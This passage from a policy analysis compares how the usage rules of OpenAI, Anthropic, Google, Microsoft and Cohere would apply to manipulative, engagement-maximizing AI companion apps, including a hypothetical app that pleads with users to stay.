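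OpenAI objected to other things. After Fagone's article made the site popular, Rohrer asked the company for more capacity. Within days of the article, OpenAI raised concerns that people could train bots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). In an interview published by CodeNewbie, a programming podcast, Rohrer said OpenAI wanted him to record every conversation and flag some of them. It also worried that people would act on a bot's advice if, for example, it told a depressed person to kill themselves or an undecided voter how to vote.

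Rohrer considered monitoring his users a gross violation of their privacy and refused to do it. On September 1, 2021, he posted an email from OpenAI that he called Samantha's "death sentence". Ten days later he accused the company of searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts, as Gadgets 360 (2021) reported.

This is mostly Rohrer's side of the story, because OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from *The Register*, a technology news site. In these accounts, the company worried about what the bots might say and whether anyone was checking, with no mention of users becoming too attached. Monitoring might have caught a bot encouraging suicide but would not have made anyone less attached to Samantha. Cutting off the app also took the bots away from people who had grown fond of them, which is the harm Jessica's sister had worried about.

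### From reviewing apps to listing prohibited uses

OpenAI dropped the waiting list two months later but continued to review applications. In *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*, OpenAI (2021) listed nine categories of prohibited content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, politics, spam, deception and malware. It said it banned content such as adult material because its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It intended to allow operators more as its filters improved.

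In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making operators wait for approval and recorded in its changelog that it had "moved to an outcomes-based approach". The changelog does not define the phrase, which probably meant that OpenAI would judge an app by what happened after launch instead of by its description on a form. A spokesperson said at the time that the overwhelming majority of apps had passed the old review and that OpenAI's monitoring had improved.

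Developers on the forum liked the speed but noticed that they now bore the risk. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one worried about spending months on an app and learning only after its release that they had misunderstood the rules. OpenAI ended registration two weeks later.

In February 2023, OpenAI merged its rules on uses and content into a single list. The list prohibited "adult content, adult industries, and dating apps", which might have covered an AI girlfriend but probably not a platonic AI friend. It no longer included the high bar for friendship bots. The changelog does not show when OpenAI removed that rule, though OpenAI had reorganized its rules around categories of applications in June 2022 and changed its approach again that October.

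The 2023 list did include some design rules. Chatbots had to disclose that they were AI. A product that simulated another person needed that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated", unless the person was a historical public figure. OpenAI had cut off Project December seventeen months earlier. A labeled bot like Barbeau's would have met this particular rule.

### Girlfriends in the GPT Store

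OpenAI restricted romantic companion bots again in January 2024, but only in its own GPT Store, where paying subscribers could find and share customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. The store opened on January 10, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling to keep a lid on all the AI girlfriends*, and OpenAI revised its usage policy the same day.

Bai (2024) explains in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* that the new policy had three lists of prohibitions. One applied to everyone, and the restrictions for the store included a ban on GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship". People who broke the rules for building GPTs risked warnings, limits on sharing, or exclusion from the store and its payments. The romance rule did not cover friendship. It also applied only to GPTs, so an operator who sold an AI girlfriend through a separate app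 would not have broken it.

Users broke the rule within two days, according to a Quartz report cited by the technology news site The Decoder, which named "Korean Girlfriend", "Virtual Sweetheart" and "Your AI Girlfriend, Tsu" among the offending bots. OpenAI looked for violations with automated systems, human review and user reports. A spokesperson told Noor Al-Sibai of Futurism that the company removed such GPTs "as we see them", but Al-Sibai still found many after a quick look. Several kinds of AI girlfriend were still in the store more than a week after the launch, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI is hosting AI girlfriend chatbots that break the company's own rules*.

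These reports cover only the first weeks of a new store, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule better later. But the rule seems about as easy to enforce as any could be, since the bots were on OpenAI's own website and many had "girlfriend" in their names. It would be harder to detect a companion app that runs elsewhere under an innocent name, and harder still to detect that an app has been tuned for retention.

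BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reported that OpenAI also planned to start paying creators in early 2024 based on how much users engaged with their GPTs. Depending on how OpenAI measured engagement, a platonic GPT that pleaded with users to stay whenever they said goodbye could have earned its creator more money without breaking the rule on romance.

### How the romance ban disappeared

OpenAI's policy that took effect on October 29, 2025, does not include the store's ban on romantic GPTs. The company had revised its policy only once in between, in January 2025, and according to the changelog that revision clarified legal prohibitions in the list that applied to everyone. The October revision therefore most likely removed the ban. OpenAI had posted the new text by October 3.

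OpenAI described the October version as a universal set of policies for all its products and services. A rule that applied to only one store would not have fitted, so the company may have removed it for consistency, without having decided to allow AI girlfriends. It also did not add a rule on romance that applied to everyone.

The ban does not survive in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the current rules for outside products listed in the ChatGPT Directory. These guidelines do not mention companionship. However, a few of their rules would make life difficult for an engagement-maximizing companion:

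- A plugin must directly address the user's request and must not try to redirect the interaction. A bot that answers "good night" by hinting at a secret arguably breaks this rule.
- It may not show advertisements or sell subscriptions, tokens or other digital goods, although users can sign in to a subscription they already have.
- It may not track or profile users' behavior unless it discloses this, keeps it narrow and gives users meaningful control.

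OpenAI also says it may promote plugins that are useful and satisfy their users, which is a better incentive than paying for engagement. But the plugin guidelines do not apply to operators who use the API to run their own apps.

### The policy of November 2026

The usage policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 does not name companionship, retention or dependence. The most relevant passage is under the heading "Empower people". After stating that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities, OpenAI forbids anyone to use its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or "to exploit people's vulnerabilities". It also forbids interference with human rights, education and access to critical services. The same sentence then gives four groups of examples, introduced by the word "including":

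- academic dishonesty;
- deceit, fraud, scams, spam or impersonation;
- political campaigning, lobbying and election interference;
- automating high-stakes actions, in areas such as employment and housing, without human review.

OpenAI had used the same general wording in October 2025. In neither version did it define "manipulate" or "vulnerabilities".

On the broad reading, the sentence forbids all manipulation, and the items listed are only examples. People normally use "including" this way. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would also be nearly redundant if it covered only cheating, fraud and the other things on the list. The heading is about people making decisions for themselves, and someone who wants to go to bed but is still reassuring a chatbot ten minutes later has lost a little of that freedom.

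On the narrow reading, OpenAI meant to forbid only manipulation of roughly the kinds it lists. Lawyers often interpret general words in light of the specific ones next to them, and these examples concern cheating, money, votes and important decisions about people's lives. None is about how long someone spends chatting for fun. If the sentence covered every attempt to exploit a human weakness, it might forbid a good deal of advertising and stop a language-learning app from making users feel guilty about a broken streak, which OpenAI presumably doesn't intend. An operator could add that OpenAI removed its earlier rules about companions.

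The wording favors the broad reading, and the policy's history supports the narrow one less than it seems to. The old rules restricted romance and friendship whether or not a bot manipulated anyone, so OpenAI can allow companion apps and still forbid manipulative ones. But it has not told operators where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so even those who accept the broad reading have to guess which features it rules out.

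OpenAI can act without settling the question, because it reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its users or anyone else. Operators may appeal. The vagueness is therefore a small problem for OpenAI but a larger one for operators, since a cautious operator may give up a harmless feature while a less scrupulous one assumes that anything OpenAI has not named is allowed.

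### The invented app under both readings

The two readings give different answers for the adults-only companion app described earlier.

| What the app does | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Pleads when the user says goodbye | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| (b) Messages users who have been away | Usually allowed | Allowed, unless it is spam |
| (c) Gives rewards at unpredictable times | Unclear | Allowed |
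| (d) Says that it is lonely without the user | Probably forbidden if it plays on guilt | Probably allowed |

The case against pleading with users to stay is the strongest, because the user has already decided to leave and the app is trying to reverse that decision. Experiments on goodbyes support this, since people stayed but didn't enjoy it more. A single "Already?" is trivial, though, and a reviewer would have a better case against an operator who had written a plea into the system prompt for every goodbye.

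The bot's claim to be lonely might count as deceit, which is on OpenAI's list, if a user believed it. Most users would not, so the broad reading of the ban on manipulation matters here. It covers exploiting a vulnerability even when nobody is deceived.

Messages to absent users are harder to object to. In 2021 OpenAI defined spam as "unsolicited bulk content", which hardly describes a reminder that someone has agreed to receive. Sending more messages to lonelier people might be easier to object to. OpenAI's privacy rules forbid classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, including profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. An operator who asked the model to pick out the loneliest users would probably break those rules, whichever reading of the manipulation clause is right.

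Whether the ban on manipulation covers the random rewards depends on what "vulnerabilities" means. If it means conditions that only some people have, such as grief or addiction, then a reward schedule that works on nearly everyone may not exploit one. If it includes ordinary human weaknesses, the schedule probably does exploit one. OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling would apply only if users staked money on the outcome.

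The November 2026 policy has a clearer rule that forbids operators to state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials. A persona that poses as a therapist could break it. The rule usefully limits companion apps, but an operator can easily comply and keep all four features.

The policy also has a new section on training AI models, which is much more detailed than the manipulation clause. Operators may not use OpenAI's outputs to produce training data, scores, rankings or rewards for models meant to replace OpenAI's own. OpenAI's stated reason is that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The rule probably allows Chai's method of picking the most engaging reply, because a reward model that only chooses among OpenAI's replies does not replace the model that wrote them. An operator would break the rule if it used the most engaging replies to train its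 own substitute for OpenAI's model.

OpenAI can protect the app's users in other ways, notably by training its models to discourage emotional reliance. The usage policy itself contains only a general sentence that might apply to them.

### If the app admitted teenagers

In 2021, the programmer who quoted OpenAI's rules on companions in *Safety guidance* found no mention of children in the guidelines. OpenAI now has detailed rules about minors but none about companions.

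The section on young people in OpenAI's current policy mostly concerns sexual abuse and harmful content. It bans child sexual abuse material, grooming, sextortion and the sexualization of children. Operators also may not expose minors to graphic material, encourage unhealthy dieting or exercise, shame minors about their bodies, promote dangerous challenges, or offer minors sexual or violent roleplay. OpenAI has enforced its protections for minors against at least one operator, the toy company FoloToy.

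Suppose the invented app admitted 15-year-olds and offered them a chaste romance. A character who holds hands with the user and sulks when they log off would not break any of these specific rules. OpenAI also has a broader rule against using its tools to "endanger" anyone under 18. That rule could cover a companion that keeps a child awake every night or encourages them to withdraw from their friends, but it less clearly covers one that has only made a child very fond of it.

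The October 2025 version had a slightly broader ban on using OpenAI's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors. In the new version, exploitation appears in the part of the section about sexual abuse. The change may make little difference, because the general ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities protects teenagers too. The case for applying that ban would be stronger for a 15-year-old, who is more plausibly vulnerable than an average adult.

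OpenAI's guidelines for plugin makers require plugins to be suitable for general audiences, including people aged 13 to 17, but do not explain whether a companion that asks a teenager to stay five more minutes meets that standard. Plugins may not explicitly target children under 13. OpenAI plans to support experiences for adults once it has suitable age checks.

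## Anthropic: bans on manipulative and deceptive products

OpenAI forbids manipulation without explaining what a manipulative product would look like. Anthropic's usage policy is slightly more specific, with two clauses about the products that operators build. One of them might cover an app that pressures people to stay, but Anthropic would find it hard to prove that a companion app had violated it. Like OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's doesn't mention companions, engagement or dependence.

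The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*

### What the two clauses require

The emotional-harm clause appears among the rules on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct. Anthropic forbids anyone to use its models to develop or support a product that employs or facilitates "deceptive techniques with the intent of causing emotional harm". A breach has two elements:

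- the product uses a deceptive technique, or helps someone else to use one;
- someone intends the technique to cause emotional harm.

A service that intends harm can break the rule without causing any. One that sent a widow fake messages from her husband in order to torment her would break it even if she saw through them. Most companion apps would not, because their operators want subscriptions and don't want to make anyone miserable. Lawyers sometimes treat a result as intended if the person responsible knew it was virtually certain, so an operator with data showing that its app distressed people might be breaking the rule. Still, most operators would take "intent" to mean purpose.

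The decision-making clause appears among the rules on fraud and predatory practices. It bans deploying, developing or supporting a product that "uses subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". Here there are three elements:

- the technique is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive (any one of these is enough);
- it distorts people's behavior, or the operator uses it for that purpose;
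- it works by impairing their ability to make decisions.

This clause does not require harm or ill will toward the user, so an operator who only wants more revenue can break it. It is less clear whether the operator must be trying to distort behavior. A European Union ban with similar wording, which El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote, expressly covers techniques with either that objective or that effect. Anthropic wrote only "to distort", which could refer to the objective or the effect.

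Impairment is the most important element, because advertisers, teachers and friends also try to change people's behavior. If manipulation by definition undermines someone's reasoning, proving manipulation also proves impairment. But if manipulation includes any emotional pressure, impairment has to be proved separately and is much harder to prove. Anthropic does not define either word in the policy.

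Both clauses govern the design of the whole product, not just what the model writes. If an operator's own server decides when to release a reward and Claude, Anthropic's model, only writes the greeting, Claude is still supporting a product that uses the technique. An operator who wrote the scheduling software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would be using Claude to develop that product, even if the persona ran on another company's model. Anthropic would therefore need to learn about the scheduler, even if it found nothing wrong with any individual message. It could perhaps do so by asking, since its contract requires operators to cooperate with reasonable requests for information.

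### The invented companion app, tactic by tactic

The clauses would probably apply to the adults-only companion app as follows.

| What the app does | Emotional-harm clause | Decision-making clause | Hardest element to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pleads when the user says goodbye | Probably allowed | Arguable | Impaired decision-making |
| (b) Messages users who have been away | Allowed | Usually allowed | A manipulative technique |
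| (c) Gives rewards at unpredictable times | Allowed | Unclear | An effect on behavior |
| (d) Says that it is lonely without the user | Arguable if it aims to cause guilt | Probably forbidden if users believe it | Deception |

A chatbot that pleads with users when they say goodbye is not being very deceptive, and its operator wants five more minutes of their time, not to hurt them. The decision-making clause fits better. De Freitas and colleagues classified such replies as emotional manipulation and found that they delayed users' exit, so there is evidence of both the manipulative technique and the change in behavior.

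Impairment is harder to show. Many people in those experiments stayed only to be polite, which is hardly a failure of judgment. But they stayed after saying goodbye, and not because they were enjoying themselves. A reviewer could defend either answer on whether a single plea impairs judgment. The case would be stronger against an operator who instructed the persona to plead every night, when users are tired and have already said they want to sleep.

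A message to an absent user is easier to defend. The user can ignore "How did the interview go?", and a reminder does not impair judgment just because it is welcome. Anthropic's policy bans spam without defining it, but a few messages that the user has agreed to receive would not normally count. But an app that waited to send its message until the user seemed most upset would be taking advantage of a moment when they were less able to decide well.

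Users see every random reward, so the rewards are not subliminal in the strict sense, but the schedule is hidden. El-Sayed and Brown cite an account of AI manipulation with four aspects: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. If covertness matters, a hidden reward schedule is a better example of manipulation than an open plea to stay. But no published experiment described so far has tested such rewards in a companion app, so an operator could deny that they distort behavior unless its own A/B tests showed otherwise.

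The persona's claim to be lonely comes closest to breaking the emotional-harm clause. An operator who tells the persona to make users feel guilty intends to cause an unpleasant emotion, even if only to keep them using the app. One twinge of guilt is probably not "emotional harm", but months of it might be. To break the clause, the claim must also be deceptive, and it may not be, because the app's users know they are talking to an AI. The operator could not simply rely on Anthropic's exemption for clearly disclosed fiction, however, because it is part of the rule on impersonation and does not appear in either product clause.

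The decision-making clause fits well if a user believes that the persona suffers when left alone, because someone who cancels dinner with a friend to keep a chatbot company has made a decision on a false premise. If the user does not believe it, the claim is just another way of pleading.

The operator told the persona to say that it was lonely, and it would have said so whether or not it was. It would therefore be a weak defense for the operator to argue that nobody can prove the claim false, since Anthropic itself is "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models.

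A third rule might apply to the app without proof of impaired decision-making. Anthropic bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, including because of their age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". This is its closest equivalent to OpenAI's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Being widowed or isolated is plausibly a social situation, but the policy's examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection, all of which take people's money. The rule would fit best if the app charged lonely users for each extra hour with the persona.

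### When Anthropic added the clauses

Both product clauses appear in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on June 6, 2024, but not in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 15, 2023. The earlier version's section on psychological harm had only two items, one about self-harm and the other about shaming, bullying or harassing people.

Anthropic most likely added the product clauses in that revision. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) describes the outgoing policy as having two parts, on prohibited uses and prohibited business cases, which matches the 2023 text. The announcement covers elections, high-risk uses, minors and privacy but does not mention the new product clauses, so it does not show whether Anthropic had companion apps in mind. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 policy mentions emotional dependence.

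Anthropic has changed the wording little since 2024. The emotional-harm clause then covered a product that "facilitates" deceptive techniques. Anthropic has added "employs", so an operator can no longer argue that the clause covers only products that help other people deceive. It has also added "deploy" to the decision-making clause, which now plainly covers an operator who launches a product that someone else built. The requirements of intent and impairment have not changed.

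In 2024, Anthropic's rule on exploiting people was separate from its bans on pyramid schemes, payday loans and abusive debt collection. Anthropic has since combined them, which makes it easier to argue that the rule is about money. But the new wording lists age, disability and social situation after "including", so the rule is no longer limited to those grounds.

Anthropic's two later rounds of changes focused on other risks. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) covers hacking, AI agents, political content, law enforcement and high-risk advice. The 2026 changes cover deceptive campaigns, elections, weapons, surveillance, human oversight and abuse of the models themselves, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the latest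 revision partly to new patterns of misuse it had detected over the previous year. Anthropic also said several of the changes formalized rules it was already applying. Neither summary of the 2026 changes mentions companion apps.

Anthropic now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", though it still allows ordinary frustration, criticism, testing and dark fiction. Someone who torments an AI companion every night for no reason may therefore break the policy. Oddly, the product clauses leave it unclear whether a companion may plead with its user every night.

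The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule on abuse is easier to enforce. Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's ability to end a conversation as a last resort, and does not have to investigate a business. But the word "sustained" shows that Anthropic is willing to write rules about patterns of behavior as well as single messages, and a rule on engagement-maximizing design would also need to cover patterns.

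### Other rules that affect companion apps

Anthropic has banned erotic chats since at least September 2023. The ban applies to adults as well as minors, so operators cannot build a sexual companion on Claude. They can still offer a non-sexual romantic companion, and this rule does not limit how attached users become to it.

Since at least 2023, Anthropic has also required operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. A notice at the start of each session or a small permanent label is enough, so an operator doesn't have to interrupt a six-hour conversation to remind the user. Anthropic separately bans bots that claim to be human in order to mislead people.

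Anthropic's rule on emotions could restrict companion apps more. It forbids building or supporting systems or techniques that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Read literally, this might cover any chatbot that notices a user sounds sad, which Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend. Anthropic gave interrogation as an example when it introduced the rule in 2024. A more sensible reading would cover an app that tracks its users' moods and sends notifications when they feel low.

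However, the rule belongs to a section on surveillance that exempts analysis people have agreed to, including by opting in on a consumer app. An operator might therefore only need users to tick a checkbox before it tracks their moods. That consent would not settle whether the app was using the information to manipulate them, because the exemption does not apply to the decision-making clause.

Operators' products that assess, diagnose or treat mental health conditions face stricter requirements. A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The operator must also tell the recipient that AI helped to produce the recommendation. The health category in the 2024 version did not mention mental health by name.

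No clinician could review every message from a companion that replies within seconds, so in practice the operator would have to stop the persona from diagnosing or treating people. If a user mentioned sleeping badly and seeing no point in getting up, the persona could offer sympathy and explain how sleep works, but not conclude that the user was depressed and suggest a treatment.

Anthropic's review requirement does not cover wellness content, such as education about sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise, or general information that the product does not apply to the individual's circumstances. These exceptions are reasonable, since few people would want a psychiatrist to review a breathing exercise. But the requirement protects people from bad advice and doesn't address dependence, which can develop without any advice. An AI companion that avoids medical recommendations can therefore become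 someone's only confidant without any review.

Anthropic forbids operators to train an AI model on its models' outputs without authorization. This rule is not about users' welfare, but it would obstruct Chai's method of tuning for retention more directly than any other rule. Chai trained its reward model on the chatbot's past replies. If Claude had written those replies, the operator would apparently need Anthropic's permission, even though a reward model only scores text. OpenAI's narrower rule concerns training models that would replace its own.

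Anthropic's examples, "model scraping" and "model distillation", suggest that it mainly wants to stop people from copying its models, so it might well permit a small scoring model. An operator could also tune for retention without training anything, by testing several system prompts on its users and keeping whichever one brought the most people back.

The prohibitions in Anthropic's current policy do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", provided that the use complies with the rest of the policy. A companion business can cite this sentence to defend selling companionship, but not to defend a manipulative feature. The sentence is not in the 2024 version, and an automated comparison in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates it to the latest revision. OpenAI took the opposite approach in 2021, when it rejected romantic chatbots as a category.

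Claude might refuse to play a clingy persona anyway, because Anthropic trains it on a separate document called a constitution, but that document does not set rules for how operators design their apps.

### Products for minors

Anthropic restricts its own consumer apps to adults, but in 2024 it began letting other organizations use its API in products for minors. It gave test preparation and tutoring as examples of the benefits. It did not limit the permission to education, so an operator could also build a companion app for teenagers.

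The usage policy requires these operators to follow a separate set of guidelines. In them, Anthropic suggests four kinds of safeguard:

- age verification;
- filters for inappropriate or harmful content;
- ways to monitor the product and report problems;
- educational material for minors about safe and responsible use.

Operators must also disclose that the product uses AI and comply with laws on child safety and privacy. Anthropic may provide a system prompt designed to protect children, which operators should use alongside their own safeguards.

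The guidelines contain nothing about emotional attachment, time limits, notifications, breaks or what a chatbot should do when a child tries to leave. An operator could cover these subjects in its educational material, but Anthropic does not ask it to.

It is also unclear how binding the safeguards are. Under the usage policy, operators "must comply" with the guidelines, but the guidelines use "should" and introduce the four safeguards as measures that operators "may include". Anthropic audits organizations periodically. If one has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to do so, and may suspend or close its account if it refuses or the violations continue. The operator of a companion that only keeps children talking might never be asked, because the companion might not produce many messages that Anthropic counts as violations.

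Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* is almost entirely about sexual exploitation. It recommends tools for detecting abuse material and explains how to report it. Anthropic also tells operators that they are best placed to address the risks of their own products, because they control the design, the users and the flow of content. That is a good reason to let a tutoring company choose its own image filter, but a weaker one for leaving engagement to operators, since the business that knows most about how to keep a child talking may also earn the most from doing so.

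If the invented app admitted 15-year-olds, Anthropic's rules would restrict it somewhat more than they do now. An adult persona that courted a child could break the ban on promoting or facilitating pedophilic relationships through roleplay, even if the messages were never explicit. That ban would be harder to apply to a chaste romance with a persona of the user's own age, so Anthropic would have to rely on its general clauses. The ban on exploiting people mentions age, and Anthropic could more easily argue that a nightly plea impairs a tired 15-year-old's judgment than an adult's. But it would still have to make that argument, because its rules for minors do not require the operator to let a child log off.

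## Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the open-weight licences

Anthropic asks operators to add safeguards if children will use their products. Google bars such products from its Gemini API. Neither company's rules for minors cover how operators should treat adult users. The policies of Google, Microsoft and Cohere, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, do not mention emotional dependence or engagement-maximizing design, but they differ on related conduct. Microsoft bans romantic chatbots, while Google has no general ban on manipulation.

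### Google: deception but not manipulation

Google last modified its Prohibited Use Policy on December 17, 2024, and that version was still in force in August 2026. The first three of its four groups of rules cover illegal activities, security, and sexual, violent or hateful material, and they mostly list content that nobody may generate or distribute. The word "manipulating" appears only once, in a rule that protects the model from users who try to trick it.

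The fourth group concerns misleading people. Google bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", impersonation, false claims of expertise, misleading claims about government or health, and passing off AI-generated content as a human's work. These rules cover very little of what the invented companion app does. The persona does not deceive users by pleading with them to stay, and the operator does not deceive them by messaging them when they are absent or handing out rewards at random. The persona's claim to be lonely could count as a deceptive action, but only if a user believed it.

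The third group in Google's policy also forbids "harmful activities" and introduces its examples with "includes", so the rule could cover more than the examples listed. It is similarly unclear how much OpenAI's ban on manipulation covers, but someone complaining about an app built on OpenAI's models can at least point to the word "manipulate". Under Google's policy, they would have to derive a rule about bedtime pleas from the word "harmful" and a list about hatred, harassment, violence and pornography.

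This gap probably predates the current wording. Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, says the rewrite introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. Google did spell out some prohibitions, such as those on phishing and non-consensual intimate imagery.

Google's rule on minors is in a separate contract. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, forbid operators to use the API in any app directed towards people under 18 or "likely to be accessed by" them. The second test matters more for companion apps, because an operator can write "adults only" on its website and still break the rule if its characters come from children's cartoons and teenagers are likely to use the app.

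This blunt rule excludes a math tutor for 15-year-olds along with an AI girlfriend, and it does nothing to protect users of an app that actually admits only adults. It also applies only to the Gemini API. Direct use of Google Cloud, the company's service for renting computing power and software, falls under separate terms.

The API terms also limit what Google looks for. For paid services, Google logs prompts and replies for a limited time, solely to detect and prevent violations of the Prohibited Use Policy and to make any disclosures the law requires. This is a sensible protection for users' privacy, but it means the monitoring doesn't cover conduct that the policy leaves out. If a reviewer found a system prompt with instructions to make users feel guilty, it is not clear which rule they would apply.

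Operators choose their own safety settings, and Google may review apps that use less restrictive ones. This might lead to a review of a sexually explicit companion, but one that begged users to stay could probably leave every filter on and avoid this review. A persona may act as the user's best friend but not as their doctor, because Google also forbids operators to give medical advice through the API.

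### Microsoft: no romance

Microsoft has kept a rule against romantic chatbots, which OpenAI gave up. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct forbids customers to create chatbots that are "erotic, romantic, or used for erotic or romantic purposes". The code also covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft offers through Azure, its cloud service. Going by the published rules, an operator may therefore sell a non-sexual AI girlfriend built on a model it gets directly from OpenAI, but not if it gets that model through Microsoft.

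The words "used for" extend the ban to chatbots that the operator didn't intend for romance. If an operator offers a chatbot as a friend and half of the users fall in love with it, they are arguably using it for romantic purposes.

The same rule has two other parts that would affect companion businesses:

- Operators may not create personas of specific people without their explicit consent. Joshua Barbeau's bot of his dead fiancée would presumably break this rule, because she could not consent.
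- Operators may not let end users create their own chatbots without oversight. Several of the companion apps that researchers audited for manipulative goodbyes depend heavily on characters made by users.

An operator that created its own personas and kept them platonic could avoid all of these restrictions, but it would still have to consider two broader clauses.

The first prohibits deceiving people, or using subliminal techniques, "with the intent to manipulate or distort" someone's behavior in a way that causes harm. Microsoft's example of a subliminal technique is a signal beyond a normal person's range of perception, so the random rewards would probably not count. The clause mentions unsolicited messages as one means of manipulation. An operator that sent absent users false and upsetting notifications might well break it, but a message like "How did the interview go?" would be very unlikely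 to.

Microsoft's second clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It applies when the exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, an operator cannot defend itself by saying that it meant well. In that respect the clause is easier to apply than Anthropic's rule on emotional harm, which requires intent.

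Significant harm is hard to prove, however. The most effective tactic in the experiments on goodbyes kept people for about 80 extra seconds, and a month with a warmer chatbot had no measurable effect on wellbeing. An operator could cite both results in its defense. Anthropic's clause on impaired decision-making does not require significant harm.

Microsoft also forbids using its services in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals. Taken literally, this would cover a companion chatbot or a spreadsheet assistant that made one person miserable. The rule is so broad that it lets Microsoft act when it wants to but gives operators very little guidance.

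The code has more design rules than most usage policies. Operators must disclose that users are dealing with an AI, test their applications continuously, arrange human oversight and give people a way to report problems. These rules show that a developer can put duties about product design into its contract, but none of them concerns engagement. Operators must also reduce misuse beyond "the application's intended purpose", but that duty doesn't limit attempts to keep people talking when this is the intended purpose.

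Microsoft forbids attempts to infer emotional states from physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as facial expressions or speech patterns. This could limit how a companion times its messages. A voice companion, for example, could not listen for a sad tone to decide when to send its most tempting message. Anthropic's similar rule has an exception for users who consent, but Microsoft's has none. It is less clear whether Microsoft's rule covers a chatbot that infers a user's emotions from what they type.

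Customers who break the code may lose access to the service at Microsoft's sole discretion. Microsoft approves some customers for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring, so it may not watch every customer equally closely.

### Cohere: deception and significant harm

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, last updated its usage policy on November 21, 2024. The policy bans "subliminal or purposefully deceptive techniques to distort behaviour or impair decision-making" when they are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

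This sounds almost the same as Anthropic's clause, but an operator would care about three differences:

- Anthropic covers manipulative techniques as well as deceptive ones. Cohere does not mention manipulative techniques.
- Anthropic requires that the technique distort behavior by impairing decisions. Cohere accepts either distorted behavior or impaired decisions.
- Anthropic requires no harm. Cohere requires that significant harm be likely.

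A persona that openly pleads with a user to stay five more minutes might break Anthropic's rule but almost certainly would not break Cohere's, because the plea is not deceptive and does little harm.

Cohere also bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or socioeconomic status. Its examples include misleading advertising, exploitative lending and "high-pressure sales tactics". A companion app uses such a tactic if its persona begs a lonely pensioner to renew a subscription before it "forgets" them. The ban applies less clearly to a persona that begs for five more minutes of free chat, because it is not obviously selling anything.

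A less conspicuous Cohere rule, which forbids activities that could reasonably be expected to harm people's psychological health, may prove more useful. It requires neither deception nor a vulnerable victim. If researchers showed that a particular kind of companion damaged its users' mental health, Cohere could prohibit it without rewriting the policy. For now, the evidence on dependence is mostly correlational, so an operator could reply that it had no reason to expect harm.

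Operators of public chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If minors use the product, the operator must comply with child safety regulations and add controls such as age verification and content moderation. Like those in Anthropic's guidelines, these controls do not address how easily a child can log off.

Cohere also offers to install models on a customer's own premises, where it would presumably see much less of what an app was doing. Cohere Labs, its research arm, publishes models for anyone to download under a different and much shorter policy. That policy bans false identities created for malicious purposes, including catfishing (luring someone with a fake online persona), so an AI companion that posed as a human lover would break it. But the policy omits the clause on techniques that distort behavior, so it would allow an operator to make a companion clingy if the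 companion admitted to being an AI.

### What comparisons of many policies have found

These gaps are typical of the industry. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Klyman recorded each kind of prohibited use line by line and combined only those with nearly identical wording, which left 127 categories. Anthropic prohibited the most uses, with 69, while OpenAI and Cohere prohibited 46 each.

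The most common prohibitions were on misinformation and harassment, which 26 developers explicitly banned. Twenty-one banned material that harms children, and only four mentioned content that promotes eating disorders. Klyman discusses some specific rules, including one against tricking people into revealing their passwords, but none on addiction, emotional dependence or companionship, although the sample included Character.AI, which makes one of the companion apps in the study of goodbyes.

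A policy may still have had such a rule, because Klyman describes the labeling as nonexhaustive on the page that accompanies the data. The method also records what developers wrote, not everything a broad clause might cover. The number of prohibitions is a poor guide to how a company enforces them. Klyman reported that Google had disclosed taking no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy.

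In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) collected every risk they could find in 16 policies by nine developers and in eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China. They identified 314 specific risks and arranged them in a hierarchy called AIR 2024, with four broad groups at the top.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test based on this hierarchy, lists all 314 risks. None of them is addiction, emotional dependence or companionship. The "Manipulation" category covers only sowing division and misrepresentation. The risk closest to a manipulative companion is the European Union's concern about exploiting people's age, disability or social situation, which Zeng and colleagues put under hate and toxicity, among the rules on harmful beliefs.

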